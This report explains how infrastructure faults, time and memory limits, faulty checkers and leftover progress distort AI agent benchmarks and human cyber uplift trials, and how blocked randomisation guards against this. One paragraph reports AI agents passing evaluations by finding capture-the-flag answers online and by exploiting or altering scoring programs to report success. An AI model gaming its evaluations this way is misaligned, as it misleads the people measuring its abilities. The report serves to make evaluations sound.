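Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands. Each attempt runs in a container, an isolated environment with a fixed amount of memory and processing power. When Anthropic ran the benchmark on a cluster in Google's cloud, its scores did not match the public leaderboard, and up to 6 per cent of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

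Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) traces the discrepancy to the way the company enforced the resources specified for each task. Its system guaranteed exactly that amount and shut down any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard used a more lenient provider. Anthropic then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. Three of them tell most of the story:

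| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specified amount | 5.8 per cent | |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1 per cent | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5 per cent | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Errors fell by about 5 points and success rose by about 6, but the fall in errors may explain only part of that rise. If every attempt rescued by the threefold limit had succeeded, success at that limit would have risen by 3.7 points. It rose by about 2 points, which could have been chance. Anthropic found that most of the tasks that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway, because the agent was not heading for a correct solution when it ran out of memory. The p-value alone could not establish this, since a 2-point rise is also compatible with half of the rescued attempts succeeding.

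Above three times the specified amount, however, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so more than 2 points of the increase cannot have come from avoiding crashes. The agent was now succeeding with methods that the limits had ruled out. In one task, some models begin by installing a large collection of statistical software, which works with generous memory. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before the model starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics they need from scratch, which takes much less memory.

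The 6-point difference therefore reflects both a more reliable test and an easier one. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed resource minimum and a separate, higher ceiling, close enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a ceiling of three times the specification.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, in which agents fix problems in real software projects. Anthropic varied the memory across 227 problems, with ten attempts at each, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. These tasks need fewer resources, so limits matter less. A team can't apply a general correction for infrastructure from one test to another.

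### Time limits, checkers and known solutions

Test runs can run out of time as well as memory. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined failed attempts on a repaired version of Terminal-Bench and found that more than half had run out of time. It also compared two harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. At the normal time limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with one harness than with the other. Most of that gap disappeared when the model had up to 32 times as long. The lower-scoring harness was mainly slower, and the normal time limit had made it look less capable.

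Their repairs also give an idea of how much a faulty checker can distort scores. They found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and correcting them moved some agents' scores by up to 12 points, although the ranking of the 19 agents barely changed. About 63 per cent of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks came from five tasks whose tests had often rejected valid solutions, much as a broken flag checker rejects the right flag. Only eight of the 28 tasks had problems with the environment's resources or configuration, so most of the 12 points should not be attributed to unstable machines. Buchanan and colleagues also cite another corrected version, by the Chinese AI company Z.ai, in which environment fixes alone shifted Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points.

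Running solutions already known to be correct can separate the environment's effect from the agent's, because any failure must then come from the test. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports such checks on several benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, 99.2 per cent of the known solutions passed. On GSO, which scores how much a solution speeds up a program, only 87.3 per cent passed. Thirteen of its 102 reference solutions were slower than the original program on some runs because the timings varied. A score that depends on speed is thus more exposed to an unstable machine than one that depends only on correctness. A cyber team could measure the reliability of its cyber range in the same way, by repeatedly running a scripted attack that should succeed.

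### Variation between identical runs

An agent's score changes from one run to the next even when the settings stay the same. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two harnesses and two settings for randomness. Each of the 12 combinations was run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points from a single run could be luck.

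This spread includes both the model's randomness and the environment's. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero the choice should be fixed, but the runs still differed, with standard deviations above 1.5 points in some combinations. Small differences in how the hardware does calculations or in when a tool responds can change a word. Two attempts often diverged within the first few per cent of their text and then followed different strategies. Bjarnason and colleagues did not hold the model fixed while varying the environment, so their figures cannot be used to isolate the environment's effect.

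Their results permit a rough check for disturbances that affect a whole run, such as an overloaded server. They report how often an agent solved the same task in all of five attempts, and how often in at least one. Assuming that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for proportions), one can use these numbers to estimate how much the total would vary if chance affected each task independently. The estimated standard deviation is 1.3 to 1.4 points for one combination, against 1.5 observed, and 1.1 to 1.2 for another, against 1.1 observed. Independent chance is thus enough to explain nearly all of the spread, and there is little sign of disturbances that raised or lowered results on every task together. Ten runs per combination could still miss a modest effect.

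*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports a more direct comparison of the same agent on the same 24 tasks, using two computer set-ups. The agent succeeded in 8 of 48 attempts (16.7 per cent) on a hosted service and 25 of 168 (14.9 per cent) on a workstation. The difference is small, but a single run of 24 tasks with four successes has a confidence interval from 7 to 36 per cent. Such a test could detect a disastrous set-up but would miss an effect as large as the 6 points that Anthropic measured.

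### What carries over to human participants

The effect of crashes on measured success depends on which attempts crash as well as how many. A crash changes the results little if the attempt was going to fail anyway, as with the harder attack chains in RAND's trial. The Terminal-Bench agents that ran out of memory were mostly failing already, whereas a host failure in a cyber trial may affect strong and weak participants alike. If the crashes are random, the earlier calculation applies and success falls in proportion to the crash rate.

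Resources should also affect results in cyber uplift trials. More memory on the attack machine may prevent crashes, but it may also let participants run heavier scans or guess passwords faster. A team that upgrades its test network halfway through a trial could therefore make the task easier as well as making the network more reliable.

The effect sizes measured on AI models do not carry over to human trials. Anthropic could detect a shift of 6 points because it held the model and the tasks constant. In a human trial with 112 people per arm and success rates of 30 and 48 per cent, the standard error of the difference is 6.4 points, so an environment effect of 6 points would be indistinguishable from the differences between people. Participants in the Tularosa study, for example, had between three months and 20 years of experience in network penetration. Researchers can't average out those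 differences by having each person repeat the task ten times, because people remember what they did. The Tularosa study needed a new version of the network for its second day, and Ferguson-Walter later thought that this version was perhaps still too similar to the first.

People also react to faults in ways the benchmark figures cannot measure. An agent's attempt ends when a system shuts down its container, but a person whose connection drops may ask a proctor for help, change plans or give up. Access to a chatbot that can suggest what has gone wrong may affect that choice.

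Anthropic noticed that its agents' success rates varied with the time of day, probably because the AI service responds more slowly when it is busy. It did not measure the effect. This finding applies to uplift trials more directly than the other findings about agents, because participants in the AI arm would depend on the same kind of service. Slow responses would delay only that arm.

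## When do environment failures bias the comparison between arms?

Slow responses from an AI service are only one reason sessions can fail more often in one arm than in the other. A team that knows how often sessions failed in each arm can estimate how much these failures changed the result.

### Dilution and bias

Suppose that a proportion *p*₁ of the AI arm and *p*₀ of the control arm would succeed on a network that always worked. The true uplift is Δ = *p*₁ − *p*₀ (Δ is the Greek letter delta). Faults end a fraction *f*₁ of the sessions in the AI arm and *f*₀ of those in the control arm, and the team scores all of these as no success. If faults strike strong and weak participants alike, then

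*observed difference* = (1 − *f*₁)*p*₁ − (1 − *f*₀)*p*₀ = Δ − (*f*₁*p*₁ − *f*₀*p*₀)

The last bracket is the success rate that faults take away from the AI arm, minus what they take away from the control arm. It mixes two effects. To separate them, let *f̄* be the average of the two failure rates and *μ̄* (mu) the average of the two success rates. Each arm lies half a gap from the average, so *f*₁ = *f̄* + (*f*₁ − *f*₀)/2 and *p*₁ = *μ̄* + Δ/2, with minus signs for the control arm. Multiplying out the bracket leaves *f̄*Δ + (*f*₁ − *f*₀)*μ̄*, and therefore

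*observed difference* = (1 − *f̄*)Δ − (*f*₁ − *f*₀)*μ̄*

The first term is dilution, which equal failure rates also cause. The second is the bias. It remains even when Δ is zero, so unequal faults can create an apparent effect where AI has none. Here are two cases in which faults end 20 per cent of sessions in the AI arm and 5 per cent in the control arm:

| | AI arm succeeds | Control arm succeeds | Difference |
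|---|---|---|---|
| No true uplift, working network | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 0 points |
| No true uplift, with faults | 32 per cent | 38 per cent | −6 points |
| True uplift of 18 points, working network | 48 per cent | 30 per cent | 18 points |
| True uplift of 18 points, with faults | 38.4 per cent | 28.5 per cent | 9.9 points |

In the second case, dilution reduces the true uplift of 18 points to 15.75, and bias reduces it by another 5.85. The ratio of the success rates falls from 1.6 to about 1.35, whereas equal failure rates would not change it. If the control arm had the higher failure rate instead, the AI arm would appear 6 points better when AI made no difference, and 21.6 points better when the true uplift was 18.

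A larger trial is more likely to produce a false significant result. With 112 people per arm and no true uplift, these faults raise the chance of a statistically significant result from 5 per cent to about 16 per cent, and nearly all of those results would suggest that AI makes people perform worse. With 1,000 people per arm, the chance is about 80 per cent.

The bias is also larger on easier tasks, because it is proportional to the average success rate. On an attack chain that 2 per cent of people complete, a 15-point gap between arms in environment failure rates shifts the measured difference in success rates by only 0.3 points. If 80 per cent succeed without AI and 95 per cent with it, the same gap shifts the difference by 13 points.

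If a team compares failure rates between arms and finds no statistically significant difference, that is only weak evidence that the bias is small. With 40 people per arm, for example, failure rates of 20 and 5 per cent would typically produce eight broken sessions and two, and even that fourfold difference is not significant (p = 0.09 in Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts).

If the team does know the underlying rates, it can divide each arm's success rate by the fraction of sessions without a fault. In the example, 38.4% ÷ 0.80 gives 48% and 28.5% ÷ 0.95 gives 30%, which recovers the true uplift of 18 percentage points. But this works only if faults are unrelated to ability within each arm, and several of the causes below violate that condition.

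| Cause | Likely effect on measured uplift | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI users load machines more heavily | Too low | Heavier use documented for AI agents, extra crashes only plausible |
| AI users reach fragile machines more often | Too low | Plausible |
| The AI service fails | Too low | Failures documented |
| Arms run on different dates or hosts | Either way | Changing conditions documented, resulting bias not measured |
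| Staff help one arm faster | Favours the arm that gets help | Plausible |
| AI helps its users recover from faults | Too high | Plausible, with related cases documented for AI agents |
| An earlier attempt leaves progress behind | Too high if the AI arm exploits more of it | Documented for an AI agent |

### Heavier use and fragile machines

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a university's live network of about 8,000 machines. When a scan turned up something promising, the team's own agent, ARTEMIS, launched a sub-agent to investigate it in the background. ARTEMIS ran an average of 2.8 sub-agents at once, and up to eight. Some of the professionals left scans running while they did other work, but they couldn't pursue several targets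 in parallel as ARTEMIS did.

Lin and colleagues warn that large scans can degrade services much as a denial-of-service attack does when it floods a system with traffic. They saw no such unsafe activity from people or agents during the study. That is only modest reassurance for a cyber range, where many copies of a network may compete for one host's memory. Overload would probably be a smaller problem if the AI arm used chatbots, because participants would still run every command themselves.

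If the two arms run on separate hosts, overload from AI users' scans hurts only the AI arm and makes uplift look too small. If the arms share a host, those scans may also slow down the control participants, which can make uplift look too large.

Even without extra load, AI users may meet more faults because they get further. Suppose the only route to the flag runs through a mail server that crashes for one in five of the people who attack it, whichever arm they are in. If 60 per cent of the AI arm and 40 per cent of the control arm get that far, 12 per cent of AI sessions and 8 per cent of control sessions fail. If 48 per cent of the AI arm and 30 per cent of the control arm would have finished without the crashes, only 38.4 and 24 per cent finish with them. The uplift shrinks from 18 percentage points to 14.4, but the ratio of success rates stays at 1.6 because the crashes remove a fifth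 of the successes in each arm. If AI has no effect on where people go or whether they finish, this kind of fault can't create a false difference between the arms.

### Failures of the AI service

Improving the test machines does not remove faults that only AI users can have. Version 4.0 of the Terminal-Bench benchmark recalibrated the time, memory and processing power for each task. Timeouts and errors became less common, and most of the remaining errors were model refusals or responses over the permitted length, neither of which can happen to a control participant.

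Connections to AI models also fail for reasons unrelated to the task. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 600,000 attempts by 23 language models at simulated workplace tasks, to find out what makes models act against people's wishes. About 6 per cent of attempts failed, and a further 1 per cent succeeded only after an automatic retry. More than 95 per cent of the errors came from external infrastructure, such as when the software could not fetch the key needed to use a model. The failures came in short bursts during which every new attempt failed.

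Järviniemi and colleagues point out that errors can distort results only if they suppress one kind of outcome more than another. They expected little distortion in their own data, because most failures probably happened before the model had produced anything. An uplift trial would be more exposed to this problem, because a burst of failures in the middle of an eight-hour session would interrupt people already at work and could affect everyone in the AI arm in that session.

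Losing the chatbot usually reduces the measured uplift less than losing the network does. Suppose the chatbot is unavailable throughout 10 per cent of AI sessions, and those participants do as well as the control arm. The AI arm's success rate is then 0.9 × 48 + 0.1 × 30 = 46.2 per cent, and the measured uplift falls from 18 points to 16.2. If the network crashed in those sessions instead, the uplift would fall to 13.2. When the chatbot gives no uplift, losing it normally makes no difference, so an outage can hide an effect but will not normally create one. It could create one if participants had planned around the chatbot and then did worse than if they had never had it.

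Whether an outage biases the result depends on the research question. If the trial measures the effect of AI as people can actually use it, ordinary downtime of a public AI service is part of that effect, because real attackers face it too. But if a team connects participants to the AI through special software that records their conversations, a failure of that software takes up time that real attackers would not lose.

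### Different dates and different hosts

Two servers that crash at different rates are enough to produce the invented result of −6 points. If the AI arm uses an old server that crashes in 20 per cent of sessions and the control arm uses a new one that crashes in 5 per cent, AI will appear harmful even if it makes no difference. Randomly assigning participants does not prevent this bias, because it does not make the servers equally reliable.

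Running the arms on different dates can cause the same problem, especially when failures come in bursts. If a team runs all its AI sessions in one week and all its control sessions in the next, a single bad week can affect only one arm. The AI may also change, and one researcher told Paskov and colleagues that an update had made a model refuse more requests. Anthropic recommends running coding benchmarks at several times of day and on several days to average out such variation. In an uplift trial, this helps only if both arms are spread over the same times.

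The target can change too. In the university study, the research team worked with IT staff to patch weaknesses as testers reported them. This was responsible on a live network, but later testers could face fewer weaknesses than earlier ones. If one arm of an uplift trial always went second on such a network, its scores would be too low. A cyber range avoids this by restoring the same starting state each time, if the reset works.

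The direction of the bias depends on which arm gets the worse conditions. If a coin toss decides which arm uses the old host, the error would average out over many repetitions of the trial. But the trial ran only once, with all of the AI sessions on a single host, so the error remains in its result.

### Help from staff

Staff can create a difference between arms without meaning to, even when the machines fail equally often. A proctor may take a crash more seriously when the participant describes it precisely, and a chatbot can help participants in the AI arm do that. Staff may also watch the AI arm more closely because they are recording its conversations, or give the control arm more attention out of sympathy.

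No cyber uplift trial seems to have measured this effect. In the laboratory trial of biology novices, Hong and colleagues kept the investigators unaware of who had access to AI, which reduces the risk. Technical support staff are harder to keep unaware, since someone repairing a participant's connection can hardly avoid seeing an open chatbot window.

The effect of slow technical support depends on the deadline. In the earlier example, the attack takes six hours on average without AI and five with it, and sessions end after eight. On a working network, about 91 per cent of the control arm and 98 per cent of the AI arm finish, a difference of 7 points. If a quarter of the control arm loses two hours to an outage, while staff get the same share of the AI arm working again within half an hour, the figures become 81 and 97 per cent. The difference grows to 16 points, and the extra 9 come from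 the unequal technical support and the close deadline.

### Equal failures with unequal consequences

Part of that increase would remain even if staff treated everyone alike. If a quarter of each arm loses two hours, 81 per cent of the control arm and 92 per cent of the AI arm finish, so the difference is 11 points instead of the true 7. People without AI need more time, which leaves them closer to the deadline, so the same delay makes more of them miss it. Delays can exaggerate uplift in this way, whereas crashes that end sessions shrink it if they are equally frequent in both arms.

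Faster participants are also exposed to faults for less time. Suppose the network has a 5 per cent chance of crashing in any hour and a crash ends the session. Someone who needs 110 minutes has about a 9 per cent chance of a crash before finishing, compared with 4 per cent for someone who needs 50 minutes. If AI makes people faster, the AI arm will lose fewer successes to crashes, even though the network is equally unreliable for everyone. Järviniemi and colleagues identify a similar risk for AI agents when errors occur at random over time and longer attempts tend to have different outcomes from shorter ones.

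AI may also help people recover from faults. A chatbot can suggest checking whether a service is running, explain an error message or provide a command that restores a lost connection. Suppose faults affect 20 per cent of sessions in both arms and 40 per cent of people would succeed on a working network, with or without AI. If nobody in the control arm recovers but half of the affected AI users do, 32 per cent of the control arm and 36 per cent of the AI arm succeed. The trial then measures an uplift of 4 percentage points that would not exist on a reliable network.

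The evidence for this is indirect. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes complex toolchains and opaque workflows as obstacles for novices in capture-the-flag competitions, and examines how an AI agent framework affects novices' entry into these competitions. An AI that guides people through a confusing tool could plausibly also guide them through a broken one. But the paper is a case study of learning, so it cannot establish how often AI users would recover from a crash.

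At the university, Lin and colleagues found an old server whose management page used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to load it. The professionals gave up on the page, but both versions of the AI agent ARTEMIS opened it from the command line with the security check turned off and exploited the server. On a Windows machine, eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness through a graphical page, while ARTEMIS, which struggled with graphical interfaces, missed it unless the researchers gave it hints. Both obstacles were features of a real network, and the study compared people with autonomous agents, but the two cases still make it unwise to assume that a fault always favours the AI arm.

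A team also has to decide whether to count help with recovering from faults as uplift. Attackers' tools crash in real life, so an AI that gets them working again provides uplift. But a faulty flag checker exists only in the test. If a chatbot persuades a participant to resubmit a correct answer that the checker wrongly rejected, the extra success is not evidence that the chatbot would help in attacks on real networks.

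### Progress left by an earlier attempt

Most of the faults so far prevent success. An incomplete reset can cause it. An earlier participant may have left behind a cracked password, an uploaded tool or an open back door, and the next person on that instance can start from there. Suppose that leftovers rescue a fraction *g*₁ of the people in the AI arm who would otherwise have failed, and *g*₀ of those in the control arm. With *ḡ* as the average of the two, the same algebra gives

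*observed difference* = (1 − *ḡ*)Δ + (*g*₁ − *g*₀)(1 − *μ̄*)

Suppose AI has no true effect and 40 per cent of people would succeed on a clean network. If leftovers let 10 per cent of the would-be failures succeed in the AI arm but none in the control arm, the success rates are 46 and 40 per cent, a false uplift of 6 points. If only 1 per cent would succeed on a clean network, the false uplift is 9.9 points. Leftovers therefore distort hard tasks most, because more people would otherwise fail. Crashes have the largest effect on easy tasks because they turn successes into failures. If someone unexpectedly finishes a chain that nobody else can, that is a good reason to inspect the starting state of their instance.

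When instances are badly reset, the order of sessions can give one arm an advantage. If control participants use the instances in the morning and AI users get the same ones in the afternoon, only the AI arm can inherit progress made that day. Even if both arms get equal numbers of badly reset instances, they may not benefit equally, because an AI may find a leftover back door during a routine scan while a novice may not recognise it. Leftover changes can also make the task harder, since an earlier attacker may have changed a password, locked an account or stopped a service.

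AI agents have used whatever they could access to pass evaluations. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes cybersecurity agents that found the answers to capture-the-flag challenges in online blogs, and agents that exploited errors in the scoring program or altered it to report success. A pass/fail score does not distinguish these results from real solutions.

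When a reset fails, the next attempt may now start on a network where the previous model has already completed every step. AISI reports that a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range, in 6 of 10 attempts. Suppose that a second model always runs on the range straight after Mythos Preview, and that one reset in ten fails without anyone noticing. About 6 per cent of the second model's attempts would then start on a completed range. In the worst case, a model that could not finish the range unaided would appear to do so 6 per cent of the time.

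### RAND's test of AI agents

Leftover progress affected one of RAND's tests. After the trial with 157 people, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to two Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The models worked through Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that lets a model run commands and write programs on a computer. The instructions were simple and contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. A person supervised the work, mainly to get around processes that had hung.

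The models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than US$20 in total. In the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, almost nobody had completed the harder attack chains. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were previously out of reach for novices and fairly technical users.

During these tests, one model used progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a security finding. If an organisation only partly cleans up after an attack, an AI agent may be able to reuse what the first attacker left, and investigators may find it harder to work out who did what. This reuse is also an environment failure for anyone measuring a model's own ability, because the second model had an easier task than the first.

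The time and cost of that attempt therefore understate what the second model would have needed alone. The broader conclusion is less vulnerable, because if the first model had already solved the challenge from a clean start, the challenge was within reach of AI whatever happened next. If the first model had got only part of the way, the successful attempt was the joint work of two models. According to RAND's summary, the second model saved time and money, which suggests that the first model's work made the solution faster rather than possible, but does not settle the question.

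Comparing the two RAND studies also doesn't give a randomised estimate of uplift from agents. They took place at different times and used different models, and in the second an AI carried out the attack while a person supervised. A few hung processes or leftover files can't explain the gap between almost no completions and a complete set. It is unknown how much of that gap comes from better models and how much from the switch to agents, because both changed at once.

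### Trials that give one arm an agent

A trial could settle that by giving AI agents to randomly chosen participants, but faults would affect it differently from a trial with chatbots. Suppose agents always complete a hard chain on a working network and people without AI never do. Crashes in 15 per cent of sessions would then lower the AI arm's completion rate by 15 percentage points and leave the control arm's at zero. Faults would cause almost every failure in the AI arm, and the problem would be easier to investigate because the team would have only a few unsuccessful agent sessions to examine.

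Agents also spend less time on the network. At a crash rate of 2 per cent per hour, about 15 per cent of eight-hour human sessions would crash, compared with 2 per cent of one-hour agent sessions. But a delay has a larger relative effect on a fast attempt. Losing half an hour to a hung process adds 50 per cent to the completion time for an agent that needs an hour, but about 6 per cent for a person who needs eight.

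Short attempts require more resets. An instance that hosts one person a day could host eight one-hour agent sessions, which gives eight chances for a reset to go wrong. If the agents succeed, each session also leaves more changes on the instance than a typical novice's would. If the arms share instances, control participants could also gain an advantage by finding a back door that an agent left open, which would make the measured uplift too small.

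When the AI service fails, an agent stops working, whereas someone using a chatbot can carry on by hand. A participant using an agent then loses the whole session unless they have the skill to take over. The choice of agent software also matters. Buchanan and colleagues found that, among failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench, the share that timed out ranged from 18 per cent with Google's Gemini CLI to 68 per cent with Claude Code. The two tools ran different sets of models, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the software alone, but it does mean that the same time limit or slow server may reduce one agent's successes far more than another's.

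Human supervision can also differ between the arms. In RAND's test, someone stepped in when a process hung, and a control-arm participant whose scan freezes needs the same help. If supervisors restart frozen programs for agents but leave people to notice the problem themselves, the measured uplift from the AI will include the effect of the supervisors' help.

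## How can random assignment keep the environment separate from AI access?

A crash-prone server biases an uplift trial when one arm uses it more than the other. Tossing a coin for each participant makes a large imbalance unlikely but doesn't rule it out. If ten people share a server, there is an 11 per cent chance that at least eight end up in the same arm. Blocking removes that risk by grouping sessions that share conditions, such as the ten on that server, and randomising AI access within each group so that half the sessions get the AI.

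Equal numbers in each arm over the whole trial are a weaker safeguard. RAND divided its 157 participants about equally between the arms, but the trial ran for five months, so it could still have had more AI sessions in the autumn and more control sessions in the winter. The summary by Aguirre and colleagues does not give the numbers in each arm by date or host.

### Forming the blocks

A team begins by listing what its sessions have in common, because a fault in anything they share can affect all of them.

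| What sessions share | Example of a shared problem |
|---|---|
| Environment instance | A dead mail server, or progress left by an earlier attempt |
| Physical host | Too many virtual machines competing for memory |
| Software image (the master copy behind each instance) | A misconfigured router in every copy |
| Date | An update to the AI model, or a clock change |
| Sitting | A late start, or an inexperienced proctor |

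*Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints* (Guarino, Kelle and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies of skilled attackers. After a daylight-saving change, some of the studies' logging tools were an hour off because the underlying machines had not updated properly. A fault like this does much less harm to a comparison if both conditions run on the same dates.

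When several people share an instance, the instance is the natural block. When everyone has a private copy, there is nobody to compare within an instance, so the team has to block on something larger, such as the host that runs the copies, the version of the image they came from or the batch that launched together.

One well-chosen block is usually enough. If eight copies of the test network launch together from the same image on the same host, giving AI to four of the eight participants balances the host, image, date and sitting. This requires staff to change the image only between sittings. Blocking on every combination of host, image version and date would not work, because three hosts, two image versions and ten dates make 60 combinations, and a trial of 157 people would have only two or three in each.

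Participants take their seats, each tied to a particular copy of the network, before anyone knows who will have AI. A program then picks at random one of the 70 ways to give AI to four people out of eight. If the group contains four novices and four technical participants, the program can balance skill by choosing two from each, which leaves 36 ways. Adding many more categories may not be worthwhile, as *Exploring Stratification Strategies for Population‐ Versus Randomization‐Based Inference* found that dividing participants into categories before randomising generally brought no substantial benefit, and could do harm when results drifted over time. Drift is less of a concern within a sitting, where both arms work at the same time.

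Both arms in a block must then work at the same time, with the same reset procedure and the same proctors. If the AI users start at nine in the morning and the control participants take over their machines at one, the two groups use the same host under different conditions.

### How much blocking reduces the sample size

Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derived a formula that covers both mixed and separate arms. They had medical trials in mind, where patients share a hospital or clinic much as participants share an instance. The design effect, which multiplies the number of people a trial needs, is

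*design effect* = 1 + (*S* − 1)ρ

where ρ is the intraclass correlation and *S* measures how unevenly the two arms are spread over the instances. For arms of equal size, *S* is the sum of *d*² over all instances, divided by the total number of people, where *d* is the number of AI users on an instance minus the number of control participants.

If an instance has five people from each arm, *d* is zero. A slow host then lowers both arms' totals by the same amount, and the loss cancels when the team subtracts one average from the other. If all ten people are in the same arm, the slow host lowers only that arm's total, so the full loss remains in the comparison. The table continues the earlier example, in which 30 per cent of people succeed without AI and 48 per cent with it, and ρ is 0.05.

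| Ten people on each instance | *S* | Design effect | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from each arm | 0 | 0.95 | 106 |
| Six from one arm, four from the other | 0.4 | 0.97 | 108 |
| A coin toss for each person | 1 on average | 1.00 | 112 |
| Eight from one arm, two from the other | 3.6 | 1.13 | 126 |
| All ten from one arm | 10 | 1.45 | 162 |

Splitting each instance evenly between the arms requires 56 fewer people per arm than giving each instance to one arm. Assigning people by coin toss achieves most of that reduction, 50 people per arm, because it also mixes the arms within instances. The even split also prevents the arms from ending up unbalanced within an instance by chance.

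Mixing the arms helps more when whole instances crash. If 15 per cent of instances crash and everyone on them counts as a failure, the trial needs about 138 people per arm with five from each arm on every instance, compared with the earlier 268 when each instance served one arm. A crash still turns ten results into failures, but five come from each arm, so it can no longer make one arm look worse than the other.

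These figures rest on several assumptions. Vierron and Giraudeau worked with scores on a continuous scale, so applying the formula to success and failure is an approximation. They also assumed that there are many locations and that a bad one lowers both groups' scores by the same number of points. In their simulations the formula was always slightly too optimistic, by up to about 8 per cent with five locations and about 5 per cent or less with more than ten. The value of 0.05 for ρ is a guess. Balanced blocks also only help if the analysis accounts for them.

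### Losing a whole sitting

Mixed sittings also protect the comparison when a fault ruins an entire sitting. Suppose a trial has eight sittings of ten people, and having AI adds 10 points to any person's score. By chance, the people in two of the sittings are more experienced and score 20 points higher than the rest.

If the team gives each sitting to one arm, with one experienced sitting in each arm, the averages are 65 points with AI and 55 without, an uplift of 10 points. If a host failure then wipes out the AI arm's experienced sitting, that arm's average falls to 60 and the measured uplift falls to 5. If the failure hits the control arm's experienced sitting instead, the measured uplift rises to 15.

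If every sitting contains five people from each arm, losing an experienced sitting lowers both averages by the same amount, and the difference stays at 10. Both designs lose the same number of people and almost the same amount of precision, but in the separate design the loss also makes the arms less similar. The Tularosa study ran this risk because its sittings mostly held people from one condition.

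Random assignment gives incomplete protection if AI helps some people more than others. If experienced people gain only 4 points from AI and others gain more, losing an experienced person's sitting raises the average uplift in the remaining sittings. The comparison is still fair, but it describes a slightly less experienced group.

### Including the blocks in the analysis

When both arms share a slow host, results fall in both. An ordinary significance test assumes that the arms are independent, so it counts differences between hosts as noise even though the design has removed them from the comparison. *Stratified randomisation* (Kahan and Morris, 2011) showed that the reported standard error is then too large, which reduces power and produces fewer false positives than intended. When each instance serves only one arm, ignoring the fact that participants share instances makes the standard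 error too small and produces more false positives than intended.

This oversight is common in medicine. *The risks and rewards of covariate adjustment in randomized trials* cites a review in which 63 per cent of trials balanced at least one characteristic when randomising, but only 26 per cent of those accounted for it properly in the main analysis. In MIST2, a trial of treatments for infected fluid around the lungs, ignoring the balancing inflated standard errors by 14 to 15 per cent. In a cyber trial with ρ at 0.05, ignoring the instances would inflate them by only about 3 per cent.

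One solution is to add block effects, which give each block a separate baseline:

*score = baseline of the block + τA + chance*

where *τ* is the uplift and *A* is 1 for people with AI and 0 for the rest. If every block is evenly split, this leaves the estimated uplift unchanged and corrects its standard error.

For outcomes that are either success or failure, the choice of method matters more. Kahan (2014), in *Accounting for centre-effects in multicentre trials with a binary outcome*, compared several methods in simulated trials. Fixed effects, which estimate every baseline separately, work well with a few large blocks. But with 200 patients spread across 100 centres, their typical false-positive rate rose from 5 to 12.5 per cent. Random effects, which assume that the baselines follow a bell curve around a common average, kept the rate close to 5 per cent throughout.

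Kahan also tested the Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares outcomes within each centre and then combines the results. It ignores any centre where everybody has the same outcome, so it would discard most blocks in a trial with attack chains as hard as RAND's two harder ones, which almost nobody finished. When Kahan reanalysed one comparison from MIST2 with different methods, the p-values ranged from 0.04 to 0.13. A team that chose its method after seeing the results could pick the answer it wanted, so Kahan recommends fixing the method in advance.

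A permutation test needs fewer assumptions. Berger, Bour and colleagues (2021) explain the logic in *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials*. If AI makes no difference, each person would have got the same score in either arm, so the analyst can reassign the arm labels and see how often chance alone gives a difference as large as the observed one. The reassignments must follow the original randomisation rules, so in a blocked trial the analyst shuffles labels only within blocks.

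Here is a small invented trial with four people on each of three hosts:

| Host | Scores with AI | Scores without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 30, 35 | 20, 25 |
| Average | 50, 55 | 40, 45 |
| Fast | 70, 75 | 60, 65 |

The AI arm scores 10 points more on average. Each host allows six ways to choose two AI users out of four, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible assignments. Two of them give a difference of 10 points or more in either direction, so the p-value is 2 ÷ 216, or 0.009. If the analyst shuffled all twelve labels without regard to host, 364 of the 924 possible assignments would give a difference that large, and the p-value would be 0.39. That shuffle includes assignments with more AI users on fast hosts than on slow ones, or the reverse, which the real randomisation did not allow.

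Under the same rule, a design that randomises only a few whole sittings is weak. If a team randomised four sittings, two to each arm, there would be only six possible assignments, so even the most extreme result would have a p-value of 0.33, however many people attended.

### GAMBiT: identical networks in different months

GAMBiT shows why identical networks are not enough. The project tested whether attackers perform worse on a network that contains "triggers", which are planted items that exploit biases in human judgement. One was a note offering passwords that were quick to try but risky to use. Beltz and colleagues gave every participant a separate copy of the same network, but the groups with and without triggers took part in different months:

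| Period | Condition | People who finished |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | Triggers | 19 |
| November 2024 to January 2025 | No triggers | 20 |
| February to March 2025 | Revised triggers | 22 (20 in the data release) |

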